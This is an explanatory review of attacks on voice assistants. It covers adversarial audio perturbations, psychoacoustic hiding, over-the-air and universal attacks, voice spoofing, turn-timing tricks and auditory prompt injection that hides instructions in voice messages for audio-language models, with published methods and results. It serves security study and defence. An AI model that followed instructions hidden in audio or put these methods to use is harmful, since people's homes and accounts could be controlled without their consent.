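# Adversarial audio, voice spoofing and timing attacks on voice assistants

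## How does a voice assistant work, and where can an attacker reach it?

A voice assistant is software that interprets a spoken request and acts on it, for example by playing a song, answering a question or switching on a heater. Amazon launched the first commercial smart speaker, the Echo, in 2014, and Google and Apple followed within four years. Phones, cars and chat applications now have assistants too. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT, a figure that includes dictation.

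Because a voice assistant acts on sound, anyone who can play a sound near its microphone or alter a recording it processes can influence what it does. Researchers have studied three ways to do this. An attacker can change what the sound contains, so that the assistant acts on words that nobody in the room said. They can make the sound appear to come from the owner by playing a recording or synthetic copy of the owner's voice, which is called spoofing. They can also choose when the sound arrives, which matters because an assistant in a live conversation has to detect when a person has finished speaking.

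Suppose Nora is in her kitchen with the television on, and a plumber is due in the afternoon. She says the wake word to the speaker on the counter, then "unlock the back door at four", pausing briefly before "at four" to check the clock.

### From air pressure to a spectrogram

Nora's voice moves the air, the microphone turns the movement into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at regular intervals. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications*, put human speech below 10 kHz. The sampling theorem requires at least two measurements per cycle of the highest frequency, so 20,000 a second would cover all of it. Many speech models use 16,000, which covers everything up to 8 kHz and loses little that matters for telling words apart. At that rate, a 10 kHz tone gives exactly the same measurements as a 6 kHz tone, so a filter has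 to remove frequencies above 8 kHz before the signal reaches the converter.

Smart speakers have several microphones, and software compares their signals to favour sound from one direction. The software also subtracts the device's own output, so that it can pick up a user's voice over the music it is playing. In an interview with The Indian Express, *‘Alexa+ is more conversational’*, Amazon's Teena Sidana described a kitchen where the device has to cope with a pressure cooker, a television and a child talking, all at once.

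The next step cuts the samples into short overlapping frames and measures how much energy each frame has at each frequency. With $x[n]$ for the samples, $w[n]$ for a window that fades out the edges of a frame, $N$ for the frame's length and $H$ for the distance between the starts of neighbouring frames, the energy in frame $m$ at frequency $k$ is

$$S[m,k] = \left|\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} w[n]\,x[n+mH]\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N}\right|^2$$

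The resulting grid is a spectrogram. A typical frame lasts 25 milliseconds and the next one starts 10 milliseconds later. If Nora's sentence lasts two seconds, it begins as 32,000 numbers and ends up as about 200 columns. Most systems then merge neighbouring frequencies into a few dozen bands, spaced roughly as human hearing spaces pitch. (Some newer models learn their own features straight from the samples.)

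None of this processing matches human hearing exactly, so a change to the audio can affect the numbers much more or much less than it affects what a listener hears. An adversarial perturbation is a change that exploits this mismatch. It is computed to alter a model's output while changing little for a human listener.

### The wake word, the voice check and the end of the sentence

Until someone says the wake word, the assistant is supposed to check sound only for that phrase. A small model scores the last moment of audio, and the device wakes when the score passes a threshold. The model sometimes misses the wake word and sometimes wakes the device when nobody has said it. Li and colleagues mention Siri starting up at "Are you serious?" Google was still working on false triggers in June 2026, when *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant* (McNeal,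 2026) reported an update that filtered out more of them. The wake word is also not a password, so sound from the television can wake the assistant as well as Nora can.

The wake-word detector also provides less protection than it used to. Amazon's Michele Butti told The Indian Express that people can hold a longer conversation with Alexa+, the version of Alexa rebuilt around large language models, without repeating the wake word. During such a conversation, other components have to separate Nora's speech from the television's.

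A voice assistant may use speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to the person it claims to be. At enrolment, the system turns samples of the user's voice into a list of numbers $e$. Later it turns the incoming voice into a second list $e'$ and accepts the speaker if a similarity score $s(e,e')$ reaches a threshold $\theta$. Raising $\theta$ keeps out more impostors but also rejects the real user more often, for example when she has a cold. Engineers often compare systems by their equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance rate equals the false rejection rate.

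Spoofing targets this check. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*, place it before the assistant recognizes the command, and add that voice-controlled products generally use a fixed phrase for it. If that phrase is only the wake phrase, an attacker could pass the check with a good copy of Nora saying two words, then give the command in any voice.

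The assistant also has to find the end of the request. A voice activity detector decides whether someone is speaking, and many systems treat a long enough silence as the end of a turn. Simple detectors use loudness and the rate at which the signal crosses zero. Li and colleagues explain that these detectors need little computation but are easy to mislead, while methods that analyze the spectrum need more computation. If the detector ends Nora's turn when she pauses after "unlock the back door", the assistant receives a complete but quite different command and unlocks the door at once. This can happen without an attacker, but a person who can add a noise or cover a silence at the right moment can shift the boundary on purpose.

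### From words to an open door

A speech recogniser turns speech into text. Older recognisers used hidden Markov models, which describe how likely one speech sound is to follow another. Current ones are neural networks that output the most likely sequence of word fragments, given the sound and the words so far.

The way assistants process the text has changed a great deal. According to All Things Distributed's *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), developers for the early Alexa had to anticipate exact phrases and keep long lists of them. Now a large language model, trained on huge amounts of text to continue a passage, reads the request and a description of the available tools. It then writes a tool call, a structured instruction for other software to execute. The tool call for Nora's request might look like `unlock(door="back", time="16:00")`.

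The assistant can also make several tool calls in sequence. Amazon gives the example of a single request that makes Alexa+ book a restaurant table and then text the plan to a friend, and says the assistant can also operate websites that have no programming interface. An attacker can therefore do more with a false command than on the old Alexa, where it could trigger a function from a list. With a language model, the command can be almost any sentence and can start several actions.

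Last, a text-to-speech system reads out a confirmation. This is a modest safeguard, since Nora will object if she hears the wrong door or the wrong time. However, Butti said that when someone asks for the light, Alexa+ sometimes switches it on without answering.

### When the model takes in sound directly

The chain described so far, of a speech recogniser, a text language model and a text-to-speech system, is called a cascaded assistant. Its parts run one after another, which is slow, and an early error carries through to the end. *AUDIOJAILBREAK* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds that everything except the words, such as tone of voice, is lost. That loss helps security because an attacker has to get particular words into the transcript, and a filter can check the transcript before anything acts on it.

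An audio-language model is a large language model that takes audio as input without first converting it to a transcript. An encoder turns the sound into a series of vectors $z_1, z_2, \dots$, each covering a fraction of a second. There are two main ways to pass these vectors to the language model.

With discrete tokens, the system keeps a fixed codebook of reference vectors $c_1,\dots,c_K$ and replaces each $z_t$ by the number of the nearest one:

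$$k_t = \arg\min_j \lVert z_t - c_j\rVert$$

The language model's vocabulary grows by $K$ entries, so a stretch of sound becomes a string of extra "words". With continuous features, a small network called an adapter maps each $z_t$, without rounding, to a vector $h_t = A(z_t)$ in the same space as the model's internal representations of text. Some models combine the two approaches. Chen and colleagues found that continuous designs were the most common in 2025, and one reason they give is that rounding loses information.

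Rounding by itself is not much of a defence against attacks, though it does absorb some noise. If the kettle adds a faint hiss to Nora's sentence, most of the vectors move slightly and keep the same nearest neighbour, so their tokens stay the same, whereas a continuous model takes in every shift. But a vector near a border needs only a small push to become a different token. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes AudioHijack, a method that gets around rounding by replacing the hard choice of token with a smooth substitute while computing the attack audio. It worked on all 13 models tested, across different designs.

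A more basic difficulty is that instructions and the material to be worked on arrive through the same channel. Suppose the plumber leaves a voice message and Nora asks the assistant to summarise it. The message is data, and her request is the instruction. Auditory prompt injection occurs when a third party hides instructions in audio that the assistant processes for its user, such as this message, and the model follows them. A cascaded assistant has a version of this problem too, because a transcript can contain instructions, but they must at least appear as text at some point. An audio-language model can respond to features of the sound that no transcript would show.

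### What full duplex adds

An audio-language model can still work in turns, waiting for Nora to stop before it answers. A full-duplex model listens while it speaks, so that a person can interrupt it. In a common design, time advances in short steps. At each step $t$ the model takes in a new slice of sound $x_t$ and produces a slice of its own, $y_t$, which may be silence, with probability

$$p(y_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_t,\;y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

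Staying quiet is then just another output, and the judgement that a separate silence timer used to make moves inside the model. (The term is loose in the literature. Chen and colleagues, for instance, apply it to any model that outputs speech as well as text.)

OpenAI says GPT-Live, its full-duplex model, chooses many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. That should help Nora, whose pause before "at four" no longer has to end her turn. It also means a cough, a murmured "yes" or speech from the television can change what the assistant does at any moment, even while it is talking.

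GPT-Live hands searches and harder reasoning to a second model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch. In the developer version, a text model behind the voice model can also take over the tool calls, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). The path still includes text, but the full-duplex model processes the microphone audio first, so an attacker who steers it can influence what the second model receives.

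### Which assistants use which design

ChatGPT Voice has used all three designs. The original version was a cascade of three models. Advanced Voice Mode replaced them with a single audio model that waited for silence, and OpenAI concedes that it could mistake a brief pause or background noise for the end of a turn. GPT-Live became the default in July 2026, though the older modes remained available. Thurrott reported at the launch that mobile conversations with video or screen sharing still used turn-based models and that GPT-Live could not yet use connected apps. An attacker who hijacked a GPT-Live conversation in ChatGPT at that point could therefore reach fewer outside services than the design would allow.

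Gemini Live, the conversation mode of Google's Gemini assistant, runs on the audio-language model Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet*. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), lists audio among its inputs and audio and text as its outputs. The model can also call functions, according to Google's developer page *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview*. Google describes it as a model for real-time dialogue, but that doesn't imply full duplex.

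It is less clear which design Google's home speakers use. Subscribers can start Gemini Live on them with a spoken phrase, according to Android Authority's *Google expands Gemini Live to some of its oldest smart speakers* (2026), but a request like Nora's would normally go through the ordinary command mode. *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google has made common smart-home commands faster, but either design could explain the speedup.

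Alexa+ looks most like a cascade. Sidana told The Indian Express that it uses Amazon's own speech recogniser, and Amazon describes a router that sends each request to the language model best suited to it. According to Journal du Net's *Alexa+*, recognition runs on the device and the language models run in the cloud. However, VentureBeat reported in April 2025 that Alexa+ contained the speech encoder and synthesiser from Nova Sonic, Amazon's unified speech model. Such an encoder could pass on more than words, but none of these accounts establishes whether it does so in Alexa+.

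### The attacker's position

Attacks on the same assistant can differ enormously in difficulty, depending on where the attacker stands. Four questions fix that position.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights, the internal numbers that training has set, and can calculate how each small change to the audio would change the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Wang and colleagues counted Siri, Google Assistant, Alexa and Bixby as black boxes in 2023. They noted that estimating the effects of such changes from outside takes a thousand queries or more, and that services limit how many one user can send. The distinction has become less clear since then, because many companies now publish the weights of audio-language models, or of close relatives of their commercial ones. An attacker can compute audio on a published model and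 hope that it also works on another, which is called transfer.

An attacker may control the whole input or only part of it. In a jailbreak, where someone tries to make a model produce content it is trained to refuse, the attacker is usually the user and chooses every sound. Chen and colleagues call this the strong adversary. Their weak adversary can only add sound after the user has spoken, without knowing in advance what the user will say. Someone who tampers with the plumber's message faces a similar problem, because Nora might ask for a summary, a translation or the phone number in it, and the hidden instruction has to work whichever she asks for.

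An attacker can send audio to the assistant as a file or play it aloud. A voice message arrives as a file, with every sample intact. Sound from a television travels over the air, meaning that a loudspeaker plays it and a microphone picks it up, along with the room's echoes and background noise such as a kettle.

A user who jailbreaks her own assistant doesn't need to hide the attack from anyone. If a listener such as Nora is in the room, though, the altered sound has to pass for something harmless, which limits how much the attacker can change it.

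AudioHijack assumes an attacker who knows the model's weights, controls only the audio data, delivers it as a file and must go unnoticed. A burglar outside Nora's kitchen window with a loudspeaker and a copy of her voice faces almost the opposite conditions. He knows nothing about the model and his sound has to cross the room, but he chooses the whole command and can play it as loudly as he likes if the house is empty.

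## How can a small change to a recording change what a machine hears?

Suppose the plumber leaves a voice message that says "running late, see you at five", and someone who can edit the file wants Nora's speech recogniser to transcribe it as "unlock the back door". If they know the recogniser's weights, they can compute a faint noise that produces this transcript when added to the message. Nora still hears the plumber's original words, perhaps with a slight hiss.

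### Following the gradient back to the waveform

A speech recogniser is trained by reducing its loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct transcript a low probability. Software computes the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and then adjusts all the weights a little to lower it. An attacker can use the same procedure on a recording. They keep the weights fixed, replace the correct transcript with the false sentence they want transcribed, and adjust the audio samples to lower the loss. Every step from the waveform to the output, including the spectrogram, has a derivative, so the attacker can calculate how a tiny change to any sample would affect the loss.

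Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, wrote the problem as

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\,\ell(x+\delta,\,t)\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)\le\tau$$

Here $x$ is the original recording as a list of samples, $\delta$ is the adversarial perturbation (a list of the same length), and $t$ is the target sentence. The first term, $\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2$, is the sum of the squared changes, so it is small when the perturbation is quiet. The second term, $\ell(x+\delta,t)$, is the recogniser's loss for the target sentence on the altered recording, and the constant $c$ sets the weight of this loss relative to the first term. The condition limits $\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)$, the peak level of the perturbation relative to the recording, to at most $\tau$. Each time the attack produces the target sentence, the attacker lowers $\tau$ and continues, until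 the method finds no quieter solution.

Such a small change can be enough because the attacker chooses the change to each sample so that they all push the loss in the same direction. A small perturbation changes the loss by about $\sum_n g_n\delta_n$, where $g_n$ is the gradient for sample $n$ and $\delta_n$ is the change to that sample. With random noise, some terms raise the loss and others lower it, so they mostly cancel out. For a recording of $N$ samples, random noise needs about $N$ times as much power to have the same typical effect, and Nora's two-second request had 32,000 samples.

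This is only an approximation, because the gradient changes as the audio changes. Carlini and Wagner found that a single large step along the gradient soon stopped reducing the loss and never reached the target sentence. The attacker has to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

### A loss that needs no timings

Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a recogniser that divides each second of audio into 50 frames. For each frame, it outputs a probability for every letter, the space, and a "blank" that stands for no letter. To turn a sequence of these symbols into text, the software merges neighbouring repeats and then deletes the blanks. The word "door" therefore needs a blank between its two o's, or they would merge into one.

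Several sequences can produce the same text. With three frames and a dash for the blank, the word "at" can come from "aat", "att", "a–t", "–at" or "at–". Each of these is an alignment, a way of spreading the text over the frames. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) adds up the probabilities of all the alignments, so nobody has to mark when each letter begins. In symbols,

$$\ell(x,t) = -\log \sum_{\pi\in\Pi(t)}\ \prod_i p_i(\pi_i)$$

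where $\Pi(t)$ is the set of alignments that reduce to $t$, and $p_i(\pi_i)$ is the probability that the model gives in frame $i$ to the symbol that alignment $\pi$ has there. If the five alignments of "at" had a probability of 0.02 each, the word would have a probability of 0.1 and a loss of about 2.3.

CTC also helps an attacker, who doesn't have to decide where in the plumber's message each letter of the command should go. The gradient gives most weight to the alignments that are already most probable.

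Minimising the CTC loss also makes unnecessary changes to the recording. If DeepSpeech already outputs "unlock the back doom", only the last letter needs to change, but minimising the loss still makes the "u" more like a "u". Carlini and Wagner wrote a second loss that stops raising a letter's probability once it is the most probable one. This made the perturbations quieter, but they were only sure to work if the recogniser took the most probable symbol in every frame. Against a recogniser that compares several candidate sentences, the output was often close to the target but not identical.

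### How loud is the change?

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the original recording, $P_x$, with the power of the change, $P_\delta$:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_x}{P_\delta}$$

At 30 dB, the perturbation has one thousandth of the recording's power. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the perturbation's amplitude is $1/\sqrt{1000}$ of the recording's, or about 3.2%. If the samples of the plumber's message typically swing by 1,000 units, the perturbation's samples swing by about 32. A higher ratio means a smaller perturbation, so at 40 dB it has one ten-thousandth of the recording's power and 1% of its amplitude.

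Carlini and Wagner use decibels slightly differently, to compare the highest peak of the perturbation with the highest peak of the recording. The result is negative because the perturbation is quieter. Speech has short peaks far above its average level, while a perturbation can be a steady hiss, so a figure of −31 dB on their scale can correspond to a signal-to-noise ratio well below 31 dB.

The experiment used the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded speech, with ten wrong transcripts chosen at random for each. An attack counted as a success only if DeepSpeech output the target transcript exactly. All 1,000 attacks succeeded, with a mean distortion of −31 dB, or about 2.8% of the recording's peak amplitude. The 95% interval was wide, from −45 dB to −15 dB. At −15 dB, the perturbation's peak is about 18% of the recording's, which a listener would probably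 notice. With the second loss, the mean fell to −38 dB.

Each extra character in the target transcription required about 0.1 dB more distortion. The attack also worked on classical music without speech, with a mean distortion of −20 dB. In the most extreme case, DeepSpeech output 50 characters a second, one for every frame and far faster than anyone talks, with a distortion of −18 dB.

Random noise too weak to change the transcript of an ordinary recording was enough to stop these perturbations from producing the false transcript. Carlini and Wagner could make a perturbation that withstood such noise, but it had to be about 10 dB louder, or about 15 dB louder to withstand MP3 compression. They fed all the audio to the recogniser as files, and the attacks did not work when played through a loudspeaker. Each perturbation took about an hour to compute on a single graphics card.

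### Hiding the change under louder sounds

Two changes with the same signal-to-noise ratio can differ greatly in how easily people notice them. A loud sound raises the threshold that quieter sounds at nearby frequencies must pass to be heard, an effect known as masking. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Deep Neural Network-Based Voice Processing Systems* (Chen, Li and Huang, 2021) explains that a loud sound can also mask a quieter one that comes just after it, or even just before it. MP3 compression saves space by discarding sound below these thresholds, and an attacker can hide a perturbation below them.

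In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) did this with the hearing thresholds used in MP3 compression. At each step they scaled the gradient so that most of the change went to times and frequencies where the recording could mask it. They also matched the timing of the false sentence to the recording. They attacked Kaldi, an open-source speech recognition toolkit, and their partial reverse engineering of an Amazon Echo suggested that it also used Kaldi.

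They reported that Kaldi output the target sentence without an error in up to 98% of cases. That figure comes from a setting that let the perturbation exceed the hearing thresholds by up to 40 dB. With no such allowance, 91 of 100 attacks that started from music still succeeded. The signal-to-noise ratio tracks audibility poorly. The strictest setting left the least audible noise by the group's own measure, but its average ratio was 19.4 dB, lower than the 21.8 dB of a looser setting.

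The group then asked 22 people to type out what they heard, and scored the answers by word error rate, the number of words that someone gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words in the correct text. The rate can exceed 100% if someone inserts enough words. The listeners' word error rate was 12.59% on the original recordings and 12.61% on the altered ones, and nobody understood a hidden sentence. When a separate group of listeners could compare the versions directly, they usually rated the original higher. This is a harsher test than a real attack would face, since Nora has no clean copy of the plumber's message for comparison.

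Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, built masking into the objective. To the recogniser's loss they added a penalty that averages, over all frequencies $k$, the quantity

$$\max\{\bar p_\delta(k)-\theta_x(k),\,0\}$$

where $\bar p_\delta(k)$ is the level of the perturbation at frequency $k$ and $\theta_x(k)$ is the masking threshold that the recording creates there, both in decibels. A perturbation below the threshold costs nothing, however much power it has. Optimising this directly proved difficult, so they first found a small perturbation in the usual way and then moved it under the threshold.

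All 1,000 attacks on Lingvo, a recogniser built entirely on neural networks, produced the exact target sentence. Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the clean versions of those clips without an error. The researchers recruited 80 people online and asked some of them whether single clips contained any noise. They reported noise in 19% of the clean clips, 23% of the masked attacks and 66% of attacks made with Carlini and Wagner's method. Listeners did somewhat better when they compared clips directly, picking the clean clip as more natural 66% of the time, against 50% for guessing. None of these masked perturbations worked in simulated rooms until the researchers optimised them for echoes as well.

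Masking only helps the attacker if the recogniser uses sound that people can't hear. Karla Markert, of the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, lists this use of inaudible sound among the possible reasons why adversarial perturbations exist, along with models that fit their training data too closely or too loosely. A possible remedy is therefore to remove the inaudible sound before the recogniser processes it.

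In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) added a filter to a Kaldi speech recogniser. The filter removes everything below the hearing thresholds and the frequencies outside the range of the human voice, roughly 300 to 5,000 Hz, and they trained the recogniser on what was left. An attacker who knew the filter fully could still force false transcripts, but only with changes people could hear. The attacks contained 24.33 dB of added noise on average, and participants in a 355-person study could easily tell them from ordinary recordings. The researchers found no working attack under very aggressive filtering, but the recogniser also got worse at ordinary speech.

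Filtering without retraining was less effective. Schönherr and colleagues had already encoded their own attack audio as MP3, which garbled the hidden sentence but did not restore the original.

### Targeted, untargeted and universal perturbations

All the attacks so far are targeted, because the attacker chooses the sentence that the recogniser outputs. In an untargeted attack, any wrong output will do. The attacker raises the loss of the correct transcript $y$ while keeping the change below some size $\epsilon$:

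$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert<\epsilon}\ \ell(x+\delta,\,y)$$

This is much easier but not always useful. Carlini and Wagner point out that a single misspelled word does little for an attacker. A badly scrambled transcript can matter more. For example, an uploader could make a transcript meaningless to get past a platform that checks transcripts for hateful speech.

A universal perturbation is a single change that works on many different recordings. An attacker targeting live speech can't spend an hour computing a perturbation for a sentence someone has just said, but could compute a universal one in advance. Carlini and Wagner left open whether such perturbations exist for speech.

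In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) found an untargeted universal perturbation for DeepSpeech. They went through 5,000 recordings, and whenever the current perturbation failed on one, they added the smallest further change that made it work, then clipped the total to keep it quiet. The final perturbation was about nine seconds of noise. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the transcript by at least half its length in characters. On recordings not used to compute the perturbation, 89% of attacks succeeded at about −32 dB, again measured by peaks. Random noise with the same peak was far less effective. The same perturbation also succeeded on 42% of recordings with a recogniser of a different design, based on WaveNet.

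Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues (2019) also demonstrated targeted universal perturbations in *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*, but on audio classifiers. A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, so making it pick the attacker's label is a much smaller task than making a speech recognizer output a whole sentence of the attacker's choice.

### Did larger training sets help?

DeepSpeech, Kaldi and Lingvo belong to an earlier generation of recognisers. OpenAI trained Whisper, released in 2022, on far more speech, with 438,000 hours of English and another 243,000 hours for the multilingual versions. Whisper's loss depends on the probability of each correct word fragment, not on CTC, and an attacker can put this loss into the same objective.

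In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) attacked every size of Whisper with full knowledge of the weights. For comparison, they also attacked a recogniser from the SpeechBrain toolkit trained only on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings much smaller than Whisper's training data. The table gives some of their results. The first three columns of figures are word error rates, and the Whisper models are the multilingual ones.

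| Model | Clean speech | Random noise at 0 dB | Untargeted perturbation at 40 dB | Exact target sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 17 of 17 clips |
| Whisper tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 14 of 17 |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 9 of 17 |
| Whisper large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 14 of 17 |

The SpeechBrain model is closest to Whisper small in size and in accuracy on clean speech, so those two rows come nearest to isolating the effect of the training data. With random noise as powerful as the speech, Whisper small makes far fewer errors. With an untargeted perturbation the two models do almost equally badly. The larger training set made Whisper robust to random noise, but it didn't help against noise that an attacker had computed. Even for Whisper large, a perturbation with one ten-thousandth of the speech's power did slightly more damage than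 random noise with all of it. (Whisper's errors do fall as the models grow, but the multilingual models all learned from the same data, so that is an effect of size.)

Whisper resisted targeted attacks a little better. The standard method worked poorly on it until Olivier and Raj changed how the loss weighted the first fragment of the sentence. Even then, the multilingual models output the target less often than the SpeechBrain model. The two largest also needed louder perturbations, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 29.5 dB for medium and 26.6 dB for large, against 37 dB for SpeechBrain. Both of those Whisper averages conflict with the paper's claim to count only attacks above 30 dB. The evidence is also thin, since a difference of three clips out of 17 doesn't show much.

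Support for more languages also gave attackers a new target, because multilingual Whisper first detects which language it is processing. A perturbation at 45 dB was enough to make it choose the wrong one. The medium model's word error rate then rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which made up little of the training data. Olivier and Raj also computed a universal perturbation that pushed Whisper towards identifying speech as Serbian. It raised the word error rate by 20 to 40 percentage points in all the languages tested.

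In *Decoding Deception*, G, Govindarajulu and Shah (2025) found much smaller effects when they attacked the smallest Whisper model and Distil-Whisper large-v3, a compressed version of a later one. At a signal-to-noise ratio of about 35 dB, the word error rate rose only from 5.60% to 5.66% for Whisper tiny and from 2.10% to 2.77% for Distil-Whisper. But they used the single-step method that Carlini and Wagner had found too weak for targeted attacks in 2018. Olivier and Raj had used many small steps at the same nominal ratio and raised Whisper tiny's error rate to 103%. The ratios aren't strictly comparable, because the 2025 attack changed Whisper's spectrogram directly and not the waveform, but a gap this large reflects the difference between the attacks more than the model's robustness.

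G and colleagues did get targeted results on Distil-Whisper when they used many steps. In one example, a request to open YouTube became a request to uninstall it, at 22 dB. Examples like this show that the attack is possible, but not how often it works. AudioHijack showed that audio-language models are vulnerable to the same kind of optimisation.

All these results depend on knowing the weights. G and colleagues also tried an untargeted black-box attack, which estimated the gradient from Whisper's transcripts alone. It raised the word error rate to 50%, but at a signal-to-noise ratio of only 1.5 to 4 dB. This means the added noise had 40% to 70% of the speech's power, so anyone listening would have heard it.

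## Do altered recordings still work through loudspeakers and on unknown products?

When Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech, they knew its weights and gave it the altered audio as a file. An attacker who wants a smart speaker to unlock a door usually has neither advantage, because the manufacturer keeps the weights secret and the sound has to travel through a room to the microphone.

### What a room does to a sound

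If the television in Nora's kitchen plays a single click, the microphone in her smart speaker picks up the click, followed by fainter copies that have bounced off the walls, floor and fridge. This pattern is the room impulse response, $h$. It describes the path from that television to that microphone, and it changes if someone moves either of them or opens a door.

A digital recording is a series of samples, and each sample acts like a small click with its own echoes. The microphone receives the sum of them all:

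$$y[n] = \sum_k h[k]\,x[n-k]$$

Here $x$ is the sound the television plays, $y$ is the sound that arrives, and $h[k]$ is the strength of the echo that comes $k$ samples late. This operation is called convolution. An echo that travels 3.4 metres farther than the direct sound arrives about 10 milliseconds later, or 160 samples at 16,000 samples a second. Together, the echoes form the room's reverberation, which can last several tenths of a second, so each 25-millisecond frame of the spectrogram also contains energy from many earlier frames.

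Reverberation can ruin an adversarial perturbation, though people and speech recognisers cope with it fairly well in ordinary speech. Echoes add delayed copies of the perturbation, so its changes no longer all push the recogniser's loss in the same direction. At 2,000 Hz, a sound wave is about 17 centimetres long. If an echo's path grows by half that length, the echo goes from reinforcing the direct sound to partly cancelling it, so moving the loudspeaker slightly can change the result. The loudspeaker and microphone also add noise and lose some frequencies.

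### Averaging over many rooms

An attacker who had measured $h$ in Nora's kitchen could include it in the calculation, because convolution has a derivative like every other step. Most attackers can't do that, so they prepare for many rooms at once. Expectation over transformation, a method that researchers first used for printed images photographed by a camera, minimises the average loss over many simulated distortions. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, adapted it to sound:

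$$\min_\delta\ \mathbb{E}_{h,w}\big[\ell\big(h*(x+B(\delta))+w,\ t\big)+\epsilon\lVert\delta\rVert\big]$$

As before, $x$ is the recording, $\delta$ the perturbation, $t$ the target sentence and $\ell$ the recogniser's loss. The asterisk is convolution, and the filter $B$ keeps the perturbation to frequencies that loudspeakers and microphones handle well. The term $w$ is random noise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over rooms and noise. The weight $\epsilon$ sets how heavily the attacker penalises a louder perturbation.

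Yakura and Sakuma collected 615 room impulse responses and drew some of them at random for each optimization step. A change that lowers the loss in one room but raises it in another largely cancels out in the average gradient, so over many steps the perturbation comes to rely on features that survive in most rooms.

They hid three short phrases, including "open the door", in two four-second clips of music. A portable loudspeaker played the altered clips to a microphone half a metre away in a meeting room, and DeepSpeech transcribed the recording. They also broadcast the clips to a radio in the same room. For each of the six combinations of clip and phrase, they found a version that produced the exact phrase in all ten plays through the loudspeaker and all ten through the radio.

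The 100% success rate for producing the phrase is partly a result of selection. For each combination, Yakura and Sakuma played 500 intermediate versions twenty times each and reported the quietest one that never failed. A version that works 90% of the time has a 12% chance of succeeding in all twenty plays, so some of the chosen versions may have succeeded by luck. Playing the chosen versions again would have given a less biased success rate.

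The perturbations also had to be much louder than those for files. Their signal-to-noise ratios ranged from 13.4 dB down to 0.2 dB, where the perturbation has almost as much power as the music. Depending on the clip, 32% to 56% of listeners noticed something abnormal, though none heard the phrase. Simulating the rooms reduced the volume needed. When Yakura and Sakuma left out the impulse responses but kept the filter and the random noise, "hello world" needed 22 times as much power in one clip and 36 times in the other.

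In *CommanderSong* (2018), Yuan, Chen and colleagues hid voice commands in songs, which a radio station or an online video could spread to many listeners. They included noise in the calculation rather than simulating rooms. At first they used recordings of the noise that their own loudspeaker and microphone added, but this tied the attack to those devices, so they switched to random noise.

Kaldi recognised the commands in all of the more than 200 altered songs when it received them as files. The team knew of no commercial assistant built on Kaldi that they could attack directly. For the over-the-air test, they tried two commands on three loudspeakers, with a phone 1.5 metres away recording the sound for Kaldi. They reported success rates of 60% to 96%, depending on the loudspeaker and the command, but measured these by correctly transcribed words. An assistant may do nothing if one word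 of a command is wrong, so it might have acted on a smaller share of the plays.

The perturbations in this test had about 70% as much power as the songs. On average, 65% of listeners noticed something abnormal, but many blamed the loudspeaker, and nobody recognised a word of the commands. Greater distances also seem possible. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) mentions another attack that worked at up to six metres, even without a line of sight.

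### Does the audio fool a different recogniser?

Both teams still needed the recogniser's weights. An attacker without them has to rely on transfer from an open model. Transfer is much harder for a targeted attack, because the second recogniser has to make the same mistake as the first, word for word.

In *SoK*, a review of attacks on speech systems, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) tested targeted transfer under conditions that should have favoured the attacker. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. They then used Carlini and Wagner's method to hide 11 target sentences in 98 clips, keeping several versions of each. None of the resulting 17,243 files produced its target sentence on another copy, even among that copy's ten most probable transcripts.

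Training the copies with the same seed did not help either. The group attributes this to small random differences that graphics processors introduce during training, which give even these copies different boundaries between one transcript and another. A second method, which made the recogniser more than 90% confident in the false sentence, produced 239,968 files, and again none transferred.

These totals overstate the evidence because the files are all variations on the same 98 clips and a few sentences. Some files also transferred when the target was close to the correct transcript. A recogniser's second-ranked transcript of "Mary had a little lamb", for example, might be "Mary belittled a lamb". When the targets were second-ranked transcripts like this, 6.5% of the quieter files and 40% of the louder ones transferred.

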